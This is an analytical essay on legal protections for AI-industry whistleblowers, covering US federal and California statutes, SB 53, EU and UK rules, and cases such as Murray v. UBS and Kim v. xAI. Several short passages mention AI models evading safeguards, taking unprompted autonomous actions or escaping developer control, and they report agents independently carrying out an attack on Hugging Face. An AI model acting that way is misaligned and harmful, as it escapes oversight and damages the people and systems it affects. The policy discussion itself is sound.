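Some secrets protect the public. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models could help criminals or foreign powers copy dangerous capabilities. Competitors could also acquire a rival's model by hiring one employee who had access to it. These risks are good reasons not to protect every public disclosure, but weaker reasons to restrict confidential reports, since an official who receives a bioweapon result isn't going to use it.

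An insider can also disclose a conclusion but withhold the method. An attacker who reads "The model gave working instructions in most of our trials" learns which model to try but not what to type. However, the company can deny the statement, and nobody outside can repeat the trials. A government can make the problem worse by classifying the standard as well as the result. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let agencies see the most capable models before release. Officials will use classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). An employee who thinks a model should have qualified can't argue this in public, because the argument depends on a benchmark that the employee either doesn't know or can't disclose.

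Export controls can also limit who has inside access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended access for everybody, including its own foreign employees, until the department withdrew the demand on 30 June. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) says that testing a model's knowledge of weapons could release controlled information to the tester. A foreign safety tester might therefore have to stop doing the work most likely to reveal problems worth reporting.

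### Can officials judge what they receive?

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, whom Katyal cites, distinguishes deliberate concealment from two other obstacles to understanding software. Code takes specialised training to read, and machine learning systems are so complex that even their makers may not be able to explain why one behaved as it did. A confidential channel removes only the concealment. Katyal accepts that source code alone reveals little, since some faults appear only when a program runs on particular data, so an investigator has to run the system to find them. For a frontier model, the investigator would need the model itself and a great deal of computing power, which an insider can't hand over.

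Governments also lack qualified technical staff, which Wilson and colleagues list among the reasons AI companies know so much more than anyone overseeing them. According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An official who can't judge a test result will probably ask the company about it. The company can send a team of specialists to explain why the result is harmless, and the official has to weigh their explanation against one employee's concern.

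The drug regulator dealt with the same imbalance by employing its own scientists, so the objection is partly an argument for hiring experts. Until that happens, some insiders will reasonably doubt that a confidential report is worth the risk. Another employee in the survey that Wilson and colleagues quote thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, though they would have preferred a more structured channel. The law's immunity covers confidential reports but not disclosures to journalists.

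Outsiders can sometimes get around technical secrecy by testing what a product does. Volkswagen's proprietary software made its diesel cars run more cleanly in official tests than on the road. Researchers discovered the difference by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them, without seeing any code. Outsiders can test a released chatbot in the same way, but not a model that exists only inside the company.

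### Insider-threat rules for AI contractors

Security officials use the word "insider" for an employee who might steal or sabotage something, and they can point to recent cases. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. Prosecutors also accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room at the company, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*.

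On 29 September 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million, if they spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years or use a model from a company that did. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), their reports would have to include how they vet staff and control access, and any known or suspected theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. They would have to recertify the information at least every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. A week later Banks wrote to the defence secretary asking for closer cooperation with AI companies on the problem.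 His letter identified no new case of espionage at the Pentagon's AI partners, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*.

Representative Ronny Jackson offered a milder House proposal in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on vetting, monitoring and "anomaly detection", meaning software that flags unusual behaviour by staff. The amendment doesn't mention whistleblowers.

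Neither proposal targets people who raise safety concerns, but monitoring software would have trouble distinguishing them from spies. Suppose a company employs two spies and twenty people copying documents to show a lawyer or regulator. A program that flags unusual copying will catch both groups at about the same rate, so about ten of every eleven people it catches will be preparing a complaint. The company then decides whom to question first, and an employer inclined to treat critics as leakers could say that federal rules required it to investigate. OpenAI searched three safety researchers' phones in September 2026 without any such rule.

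Foreign employees have the most to fear. Senator Jim Banks has focused on Chinese nationals in American labs (Fox, *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*), and employees whose visas depend on their jobs may not want to draw attention by complaining about anything.

S. 5601 could also help insiders. It would require contractors to report models that evade safeguards or take "unprompted autonomous actions" within seven days of discovering that the problem is material, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The Pentagon would then learn of some dangers without anyone having to risk a job. Failing to report would break a regulation even if the danger itself broke no law, so an employee who disclosed the omission in confidence would probably qualify for the 2016 immunity.

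Much depends on how the Pentagon would write the regulations. It could model them on a separate draft programme for reporting AI incidents, described in Mondaq's *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DOD*, which would create a process for protected disclosures by service members, civilian staff and contractors' employees. Current law protects employees of federal contractors who report certain misconduct involving federal contracts. The Senate voted in April 2026 to extend that protection to those who refuse an illegal order, according to Congress Docket (2026), and the bill was pending in the House in May. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed his AI whistleblower bill through the Senate in the same month that Banks and Gillibrand introduced theirs, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending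 in November.

If Congress passes the security rules first, companies will have to monitor their employees before a federal law specifically protects employees who raise warnings. Adding a sentence to S. 5601 stating that a legally protected disclosure is not an insider-threat incident would remove much of the risk. This would do little to weaken the Pentagon's defenses against spies, because a spy has no reason to report to an American official.

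## How do courts judge a dismissed insider's claim?

The 2016 immunity for confidential reports can defeat a trade secret lawsuit, but it gives no remedy to an insider who has been dismissed. In almost every US state, employers may dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, so a dismissed insider has to find a statute that forbids the employer's reason and meet all of its conditions. Many claims fail on one of those conditions before anyone examines whether the danger was real.

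### The steps of a claim

Judges and juries follow roughly the same steps under each of the main statutes. Trevor Murray's lawsuit against the Swiss bank UBS illustrates these steps. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The facts below come from Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024).

1. The statute must cover both the employee and the employer. Murray was a research strategist at UBS, and Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies whose shares trade publicly.
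2. The disclosure must be protected activity. Murray told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports to customers, which SEC rules required him to certify as his own independent views. He needed a reasonable belief that this broke the rules, not proof.
3. The people behind the decision must have known of the disclosure, or at least suspected it. Murray's supervisor heard the complaint and later recommended removing him.
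4. The employer must have done the employee some harm at work. UBS dismissed Murray, but demotion, suspension, threats and harassment also count.
5. The disclosure must have helped to cause that harm.
6. The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.
7. If the employer can't prove that, the employee gets a remedy. Murray's jury awarded him $903,300.

### Who has to prove what

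Murray had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that his complaint was a "contributing factor" in his dismissal. UBS then had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed him even without the complaint.

The difference matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose jurors think it 60% likely that a report helped to cause a dismissal, and 65% likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway for poor work. The employee has met her burden because 60% is more than half. The company needs clear and convincing evidence, which has no official percentage but which lawyers often put at about 75%, so it has not met its burden. She wins, even though the jurors think she would probably have lost the job anyway. Plaintiffs in most civil suits must prove that the harm would not have happened without the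 defendant's wrongful act, and under that rule she would have lost on the same evidence.

Courts therefore resolve most doubts against the employer, which is reasonable because the employer has the records. In a lawsuit an employee can demand records that outsiders never see, such as those showing how OpenAI treated other staff who used disappearing messages. However, the rule may make a manager hesitate to dismiss a poor worker who has recently complained. UBS and its supporters warned the Supreme Court that innocent employers would be held liable. The justices replied that Congress had deliberately chosen a test that favours employees.

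UBS argued that nothing showed the supervisor bore Murray any ill will. He had given Murray a strong review not long before. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed that a whistleblower must prove "retaliatory intent" and threw out the verdict. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in February 2024. A manager who likes an employee but dismisses him because his complaint annoyed a trading desk has still punished him for complaining. Justice Samuel Alito added in a separate opinion that an employee must still show that the disclosure was one reason for the decision. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, highlighted that opinion for its clients.

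In February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out the verdict for Murray a second time, because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. Judge Michael Park said that such a factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision" (Claims Journal, 2025). Murray had worked at UBS only briefly, according to the opinion, which his lawyers reprinted in *Murray v UBS Securities Appendix* (2025), and his lawsuit has lasted far longer than his employment.

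The two wordings can lead to different results. Suppose a manager complains in an email about an insider's report, and the insider then loses her job in layoffs that the company says it planned by seniority. Under the wording Murray's jury heard, the email might be enough for jurors to find that her report was a contributing factor, and the company would then need clear and convincing proof of how it planned the layoffs. Under Park's wording, she would first have to show that her report actually helped put her on the list, and the company has the documents that could show this.

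In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Murray asked the Supreme Court to take the case again, saying that eight federal appeals courts use the broader wording and only the Second Circuit rejects it. The count comes from an interested party, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has certainly used the broader wording. SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) records that the justices turned him down on 24 November 2025, so he again needed a new trial, eleven years after filing suit.

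### Telling a manager and telling the SEC

Murray told only his supervisor, which is enough under Sarbanes-Oxley but not under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Paul Somers's Dodd-Frank claim failed because he had reported only internally.

In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who meet the Act's definition of a whistleblower, which is someone who gives the SEC information about a breach of securities law. Digital Realty, a company that owns data centres, dismissed Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. He hadn't told the SEC. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for taking a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to the Labor Department, so he sued under Dodd-Frank, which gives employees years to sue and doubles the lost pay they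 can recover. In ruling against him, the Court set aside an SEC rule meant to protect people who reported only within their company.

The Court's reading of the text is hard to fault, but the result is awkward for both employees and companies. Most insiders who received SEC awards in 2021 had first raised the matter inside the company, and Dodd-Frank doesn't cover retaliation against them at that stage. A careful lawyer would now tell an employee to write to the SEC before speaking to a manager, or on the same day. Companies generally say they want to hear about problems before the government does, but Digital Realty's win gave employees a reason to go to the SEC first.

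### Section 1102.5 and its gap

Neither federal law is much help to someone at a private company in California who complains to a manager about safety. They rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Helpfully for AI safety staff, the statute protects a report even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. It also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes they have made a report or might make one, so a company that dismisses the wrong person can still be liable. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a report counts even if the recipient already knows about the problem.

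The state's leading decision on how to prove such a claim is *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through Lowe's hardware stores. He said his manager told him to tint slow-selling paint in colours nobody wanted, so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson reported this twice to the company's ethics hotline and confronted the manager. PPG investigated and told the manager to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Lawson's reviews got worse, and PPG dismissed him, saying he had missed his sales targets.

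A federal trial judge ruled for PPG without a trial, using an older test from discrimination law that ultimately requires the employee to show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. California's Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. Under the state's own version of the Sarbanes-Oxley burdens, Lawson had only to show that his report contributed to his dismissal. PPG then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. An employee with disappointing sales figures can therefore win even if the figures are genuine and the employer cared about them.

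Section 1102.5 requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows a breach of a statute, rule or regulation, which leaves out dangers that break no law.

Californian judges also recognise a claim for wrongful dismissal against public policy, which needs no whistleblower statute, but the policy must come from a law. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court let an aircraft parts inspector sue on this basis. He had objected that his employer was shipping parts that had failed inspection, and the court found the required policy in federal air safety regulations. An AI tester who objects to the release of a model that failed an inspection, or never had one, often has no such regulation to rely on.

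### A researcher and an untested model

Suppose a researcher at a privately held AI developer in San Francisco notices that nobody has tested whether a new model can break into the control systems of power stations. She tells her manager that this could be dangerous. The company releases the model and dismisses her six weeks later, citing a reorganisation.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | Section 1102.5 |
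|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Publicly traded companies, their subsidiaries and some of their contractors | Private and public companies | Private and public companies in California |
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC | A manager, a colleague with power to investigate, or a government body |
| Subject of the report | Fraud on shareholders, certain other frauds, breaches of SEC rules | Breaches of securities law | Breaches of any state or federal statute, or of any local, state or federal rule |
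| Main remedies | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs | Reinstatement, double lost pay, legal costs | Lost pay and other damages, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, legal costs |
| Can a contract send the claim to arbitration? | No | Yes, according to the appeals courts that have ruled | Usually |

Her Sarbanes-Oxley claim fails because the company's shares aren't publicly traded. She might argue that the company is a contractor of a listed company that uses its models. The Supreme Court extended the Act to contractors' employees in 2014, but that case was about people who ran mutual funds, and trial judges have been reluctant to apply the ruling much more broadly.

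Dodd-Frank covers private companies, and securities law applies to them because they too sell shares to investors. But an insider who told only her manager has no Dodd-Frank claim, because *Digital Realty* limits protection to people who reported to the SEC. Reporting to the SEC after her dismissal wouldn't help, since the company can't have dismissed her for a report she hadn't yet made.

Section 1102.5 fits her claim much better. It covers her employer, and her manager was a proper person to tell. The manager obviously knew about the report, and the six weeks between it and her dismissal are some evidence that it was the cause. Her difficulty is that she reported a danger rather than a possible breach of law. If she had said, "We told customers we test for this, and we haven't," she would have been reporting a possible breach of the laws against deceptive advertising. A court could well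 protect only that second version, even though the missing test and the risk to the power stations are the same in both. California's 2025 law on frontier developers may help her if it makes skipping the test a violation.

If the company's shares were publicly traded, Sarbanes-Oxley would cover her employer, and a report to her manager would count. She would still have to connect the missing test to investors, which would be fairly easy if the company's annual report claimed that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and she had told her manager that this was no longer true. If she had said only that the model might be dangerous, a judge would probably find that she hadn't reported any kind of fraud. Dodd-Frank still wouldn't help her unless she had gone to the SEC, and section 1102.5 would apply as before. A listing would therefore give her one more possible claim, which would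 have a short deadline and which no contract could keep out of court.

### Attaullah Baig and Meta

Baig's suit against Meta shows how much can depend on that connection to investors. He ran security at WhatsApp from 2021 until Meta dismissed him in February 2025. Meta says he was a lower-level engineer who exaggerates his role.

Hendrix (2025) sets out Baig's allegations in *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*. Soon after joining, he ran a simulated attack with his team and found that about 1,500 engineers could take users' personal data without leaving a trace. In October 2022 he gave WhatsApp's leaders a list of six failures, including the lack of a round-the-clock team to detect breaches and the takeover of about 100,000 accounts a day. He later wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and accused the company's central security team of falsifying reports. He says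 his treatment worsened over the two years after he complained. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), he claims Meta fired him soon after he told Zuckerberg that he had gone to federal securities regulators.

Meta denies all this and says that Baig left because of poor performance, which it says several senior engineers independently confirmed. NDTV's *Ex-WhatsApp Executive Sues Meta Over Alleged Security Failures* (2025) reports Meta's statement that the Labor Department dismissed his first complaint and found no retaliation. That finding counts against him, though only Meta's account of it is public in any detail, and it doesn't bind the court. If the department hasn't reached a final decision on a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within 180 days, the employee may take it to a federal judge, who considers the claim afresh. Baig did this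 in September 2025.

In March 2026 Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit against Meta but allowed him to try again. The Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes his reports as concerning possible breaches of a Federal Trade Commission order. That 2020 order covered the privacy of Facebook's users and came with a $5 billion penalty. Breaking it would be illegal, and perhaps very expensive for shareholders, but Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect every report of illegal conduct. According to a summary in Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, the suit was dismissed because Baig hadn't connected his cybersecurity reports to internal accounting controls, the checks that keep a company's books accurate.

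Baig rewrote his complaint, and by September the court had accepted that part of it plausibly described protected activity, because he said he had reported breaches of SEC rules (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then argued that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation didn't know about any protected report (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). On 27 November the judge ruled that Meta and three of its executives must face the claim.

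When a company asks for a dismissal at this stage, the judge assumes that the employee's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a breach of the statute. None of these rulings therefore means that Meta retaliated, or that 1,500 engineers could take users' data. The case took more than a year to get past this stage. Baig still has to prove his allegations, and Meta would then need clear and convincing evidence for its account of his poor work.

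### Devin Kim, xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued on 9 June 2026, three days before the planned stock market listing of SpaceX, which owns xAI. xAI dismissed him in September 2025, when it was still a private company, and he relies on California law. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that he now heads an AI safety think tank. The think tank, the Center for AI Safety, named him president a week before he sued.

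Kim alleges that he kept pressing for safeguards on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* also reports his claims that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and misrepresented figures about a coding model to avoid an audit that European Union rules required. Kim had scheduled a presentation of his safety findings for mid-September. Before he could give it, he says, Ba called him in and said they should go their separate ways. Neither company commented when he sued, and no court is known to have ruled on any of these claims.

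His lawyers have plainly drafted the claim with the gap in section 1102.5 in mind. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* quotes their allegation that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This turns a warning about danger into a warning about future lawbreaking. The statute refers to information that discloses a violation, so a judge will have to decide whether a predicted violation counts. xAI will probably argue that a rude or hateful chatbot isn't in itself illegal.

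The alleged evasion of the European audit is the most concrete misconduct in the complaint, but it too is hard to fit under Section 1102.5, which covers federal, state and local law but not European regulations. Kim's lawyers would need to show that misleading a European auditor also broke some American law, or that he reasonably believed it did. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, too late for his case.

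If Kim's dates are right, the timing of his dismissal is better evidence than it was for OpenAI's safety researchers, because a dismissal just before a scheduled presentation to the company's leaders is harder to attribute to chance. According to the lawsuit, Musk wanted proper testing and stepped in when Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one. That makes Kim's concerns look reasonable, but it also lets xAI argue that its chief executive agreed with him and had no reason to punish him. The argument may not help xAI much, because an employer is usually responsible for what its managers do, so Ba's motives could be enough to support Kim's claim.

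### Arbitration

Kim and Baig have taken their disputes to a public court, but many employees can't because they agreed, on joining or leaving a company, to settle disputes by arbitration. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker who works without a jury and usually behind closed doors. The decision normally stays private and sets no precedent, and a court can overturn it only on narrow grounds, such as when the arbitrator was biased or exceeded the powers the contract gave. Arbitration is often quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, which can suit an employee who mainly wants compensation, but it is a poor way for the public to learn whether a product is dangerous.

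California passed a law in 2019 to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of a job, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2023 because it conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act. Congress has exempted Sarbanes-Oxley claims from forced arbitration. In a case brought by an employee named Luong, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent two state-law claims to arbitration in November 2024 but kept the Sarbanes-Oxley claim, which it later refused to dismiss. The researcher at the private AI developer has no Sarbanes-Oxley claim. If she signed an arbitration clause, her employer can move the section 1102.5 claim, which suits her best, to arbitration.

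Employers can use arbitration to bring claims against insiders as well as to defend against them. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta went to an arbitrator, who issued an interim award that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. Her lawyers call the award *ex parte* in their *Motion to Vacate Interim Arb. Award and Motion for P.I* (2026), meaning that the arbitrator heard only Meta's side before issuing it. The award didn't stop the publisher from selling the book, which became a number one bestseller.

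In June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. She argues in her *Complaint* (2026) that she signed the contract under duress and that the order is a "vague and overbroad prior restraint", meaning that it silences people before they speak. She also relies on a federal law that lets people with sexual harassment claims refuse arbitration. Meta answers that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a payout of $780,000, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026). That is a better argument than OpenAI had for its old exit terms, which threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. If Meta paid for her promise, it has some claim to hold her to it, but it is less obvious that a private promise should keep a former executive from telling the public about serious wrongdoing.

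The judge ruled against her on 4 September without needing to settle that argument. She had given up her right to challenge the arbitration in court by taking part in it "thoroughly" for more than a year before suing, according to *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026). An insider who stays away from an arbitration may lose it by default, but taking part for too long may forfeit the right to object. The safest course is to object in court at the start, when an insider is least likely to have the lawyer and money this requires.

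Neither the interim award nor the September ruling found the memoir to be true or false. The arbitrator dealt with a promise not to disparage Meta, which even accurate criticism can break.

### Settlement

Even a claim that gets past arbitration seldom reaches a verdict. Murray's legal bills came to $1.77 million, almost twice what the jury awarded him, and UBS no longer has to pay either sum unless he wins again. A company faces similar bills and also has to hand over internal documents it may want to keep private. Both sides therefore have reasons to settle, and the employer will usually want confidentiality in return.

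In California, once someone has filed a claim of harassment or discrimination, a settlement can't keep the underlying facts secret. That rule doesn't cover the facts behind a safety complaint. The SEC's rule against impeding reports would still let the insider talk to the SEC, but only about securities law. If Kim or Baig settled, each could get a fair sum for a lost job without anyone outside the companies finding out whether Grok's testing or WhatsApp's security was as bad as they say.

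## What do the new AI whistleblower laws protect, and what do they leave out?

The researcher who warned her manager about an untested model had a weak claim under the general statutes, because she reported a danger rather than a breach of law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings like hers. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, and a bill in Congress would protect AI insiders nationwide. Britain has no whistleblower law for AI, but its general law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, covers warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken.

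| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act | UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | All of a frontier developer's employees for breaches of law; only those who handle serious risks for other dangers | Employees, former staff, job applicants, contractors, and relatives who might suffer for the report | Workers, including many agency staff and contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
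| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53; catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to anyone's health or safety, cover-ups | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failures to respond to a danger; lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | A manager, a colleague with power to investigate, the state attorney general, a federal authority | The employer or an official body; the public in some cases | The employer or a designated regulator; the press under strict conditions | A manager, a colleague with power to act, a regulator, law enforcement, Congress |
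| Does a danger that breaks no law count? | Yes, if it is catastrophic | Only if it defeats the purpose of a rule | Yes | Yes, if it is "substantial and specific" |
| Can a contract remove the protection? | It can't forbid the disclosure but can probably require arbitration | No | No | No |
| Remedies | Damages, early court orders, legal fees | Set by each country, with full compensation | Compensation without a cap | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
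| Rewards | None | None | None | None |

### California's two levels of protection

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue of more than $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, could identify only two companies above the computing threshold in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Others have probably crossed it since.

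The state's general whistleblower statute protects reports of any breach of law, so every employee of these companies may report a breach of SB 53. The Act's main contribution was to create new legal duties whose breach employees can report. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially misleading statements about those risks. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk. An engineer who knows that a large developer's published account of its safety practices is false is now legally protected when reporting this to an official.

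California's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, gives extra protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public even if the company has broken no rule. It isn't clear how many people this covers. Theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident, so LawAI thinks a court could include most information security staff, or could limit the group to the safety team. Neither reading covers contractors, though developers often hire them to test models for weaknesses. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists their removal among the amendments.

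The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk. By the definition that FindLaw gives, this is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
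- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Under these conditions, an employee who thinks a release will almost certainly kill 40 people has no protection on this ground, but one who sees a 2% chance of 60 deaths may have it, even though the expected number of deaths is 1.2 rather than about 40. The Institute for Law & AI complained that an early draft did not cover a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and the final Act does not cover one either. The Act also excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large.

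The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test because OpenAI's agents carried it out by themselves. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told the government. Under SB 53, the employee's protection would depend on how much harm they expected. There is no sign that the attack did close to $1 billion of damage, so an employee who predicted it exactly would have had a weaker claim to protection than one who reasonably feared something far worse.

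SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update, and must share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. LawAI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest hunch can therefore follow the company's procedure correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the new section if the company fires them.

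Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the Act for lacking a proper time limit and set of remedies. The criticism of the remedies is too harsh, because a judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that a company retaliated can order it to stop or undo the retaliation while the case continues. In deciding, the judge must consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to speak. Such an order is a greater threat to a company than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000. That is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

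### Europe and Britain

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for insiders to report confidentially or anonymously. Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, who advised on the tool, describes it as the world's first whistleblowing channel to specialise in AI.

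The Directive mainly protects reports of breaches, so it has the same gap as California's general statute. The gap is smaller in practice because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Releasing such a model without testing it for an obvious danger may well violate that requirement.

The Directive's burden of proof favors employees more than that of any American law. Once employees show that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for some other, justified reason. The Directive also protects some disclosures to the public, including those made after official channels have failed to act in time and those about an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. LawAI notes that the Directive protects relatives too, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where couples often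 both work in AI.

Britain's Act protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, among other things, that somebody's health or safety is "likely" to be endangered. It sets no minimum number of deaths, but in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) an appeal tribunal took "likely" in the same Act to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will kill thousands of people might therefore not be protected, unless she can also point to a legal duty that the company has broken. A dismissed employee must usually also show that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, not just a contributing one.

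### The bill in Congress

The bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), has no revenue or computing threshold. It covers almost any employer whose conduct involves AI, including a hospital or a bank, but excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor. It protects reports of danger, breaches of federal law, and security failures that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology. Some people who worry more about China than about the models themselves support protecting reports of these security failures.

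As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a dismissed insider would first file a complaint with the Labor Department and could go to federal court if it made no decision within 180 days. The burdens of proof would also be the same. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first.

The bill gives an insider six years to sue, but the insider must first file a complaint. For that complaint, the bill uses the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which gives employees only 90 days. Legal 500 highlights the six-year period, which could mislead an insider. Paul Somers lost his Sarbanes-Oxley claim by missing a similar early deadline.

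Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, support the bill but list its gaps. These matter most for a few groups of people:

- **Outside evaluators.** Someone at an organisation like METR who finds that a developer misreported a test works for METR, not the developer. Since METR may not even be paid for its work, its staff might not count as the developer's contractors either.
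- **Foreign staff.** A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. The Labor Department would have 180 days to decide the complaint.
- **Senior staff with unvested equity.** The bill doubles "back pay" without saying whether that includes shares, and courts disagree about whether it would.

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median Anthropic engineer's pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, doubling it would roughly replace one year's total pay. It wouldn't replace later vesting or any rise in the shares' value, which at a fast-growing company could be worth much more than the salary.

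The bill also might not have helped Tomek Korbak, the OpenAI researcher who says the company fired him partly over how he communicated with METR. It protects disclosures to officials, to Congress and inside the company, but neither it nor SB 53 lists private evaluators such as METR.

### The untested model again

Suppose the researcher works for a frontier developer. For SB 53 to protect her report of a danger, she must show that handling serious risks is part of her job, which is easy if she tests models for safety but harder if she designs their training. An attack on power stations could easily do $1 billion of damage, but the risk wouldn't count if she warned only that criminals could use the model for such an attack, because a human would be directing it. She would need to have feared that the model might attack by itself. She also reported a missing test rather than an alarming result,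 so the company would say she had no grounds for thinking the danger was specific.

She has a much better claim if the company is a large developer and its published framework promises to test for dangerous hacking ability. Releasing the model without the test would then break SB 53, and she would be protected whatever her job. California also presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report protected by the state's general whistleblower statute, and the company dismissed her after six weeks. But if the framework had promised less, skipping the test would not have broken the law. She might also have to take either claim to a private arbitrator, because SB 53 has no clause on arbitration.

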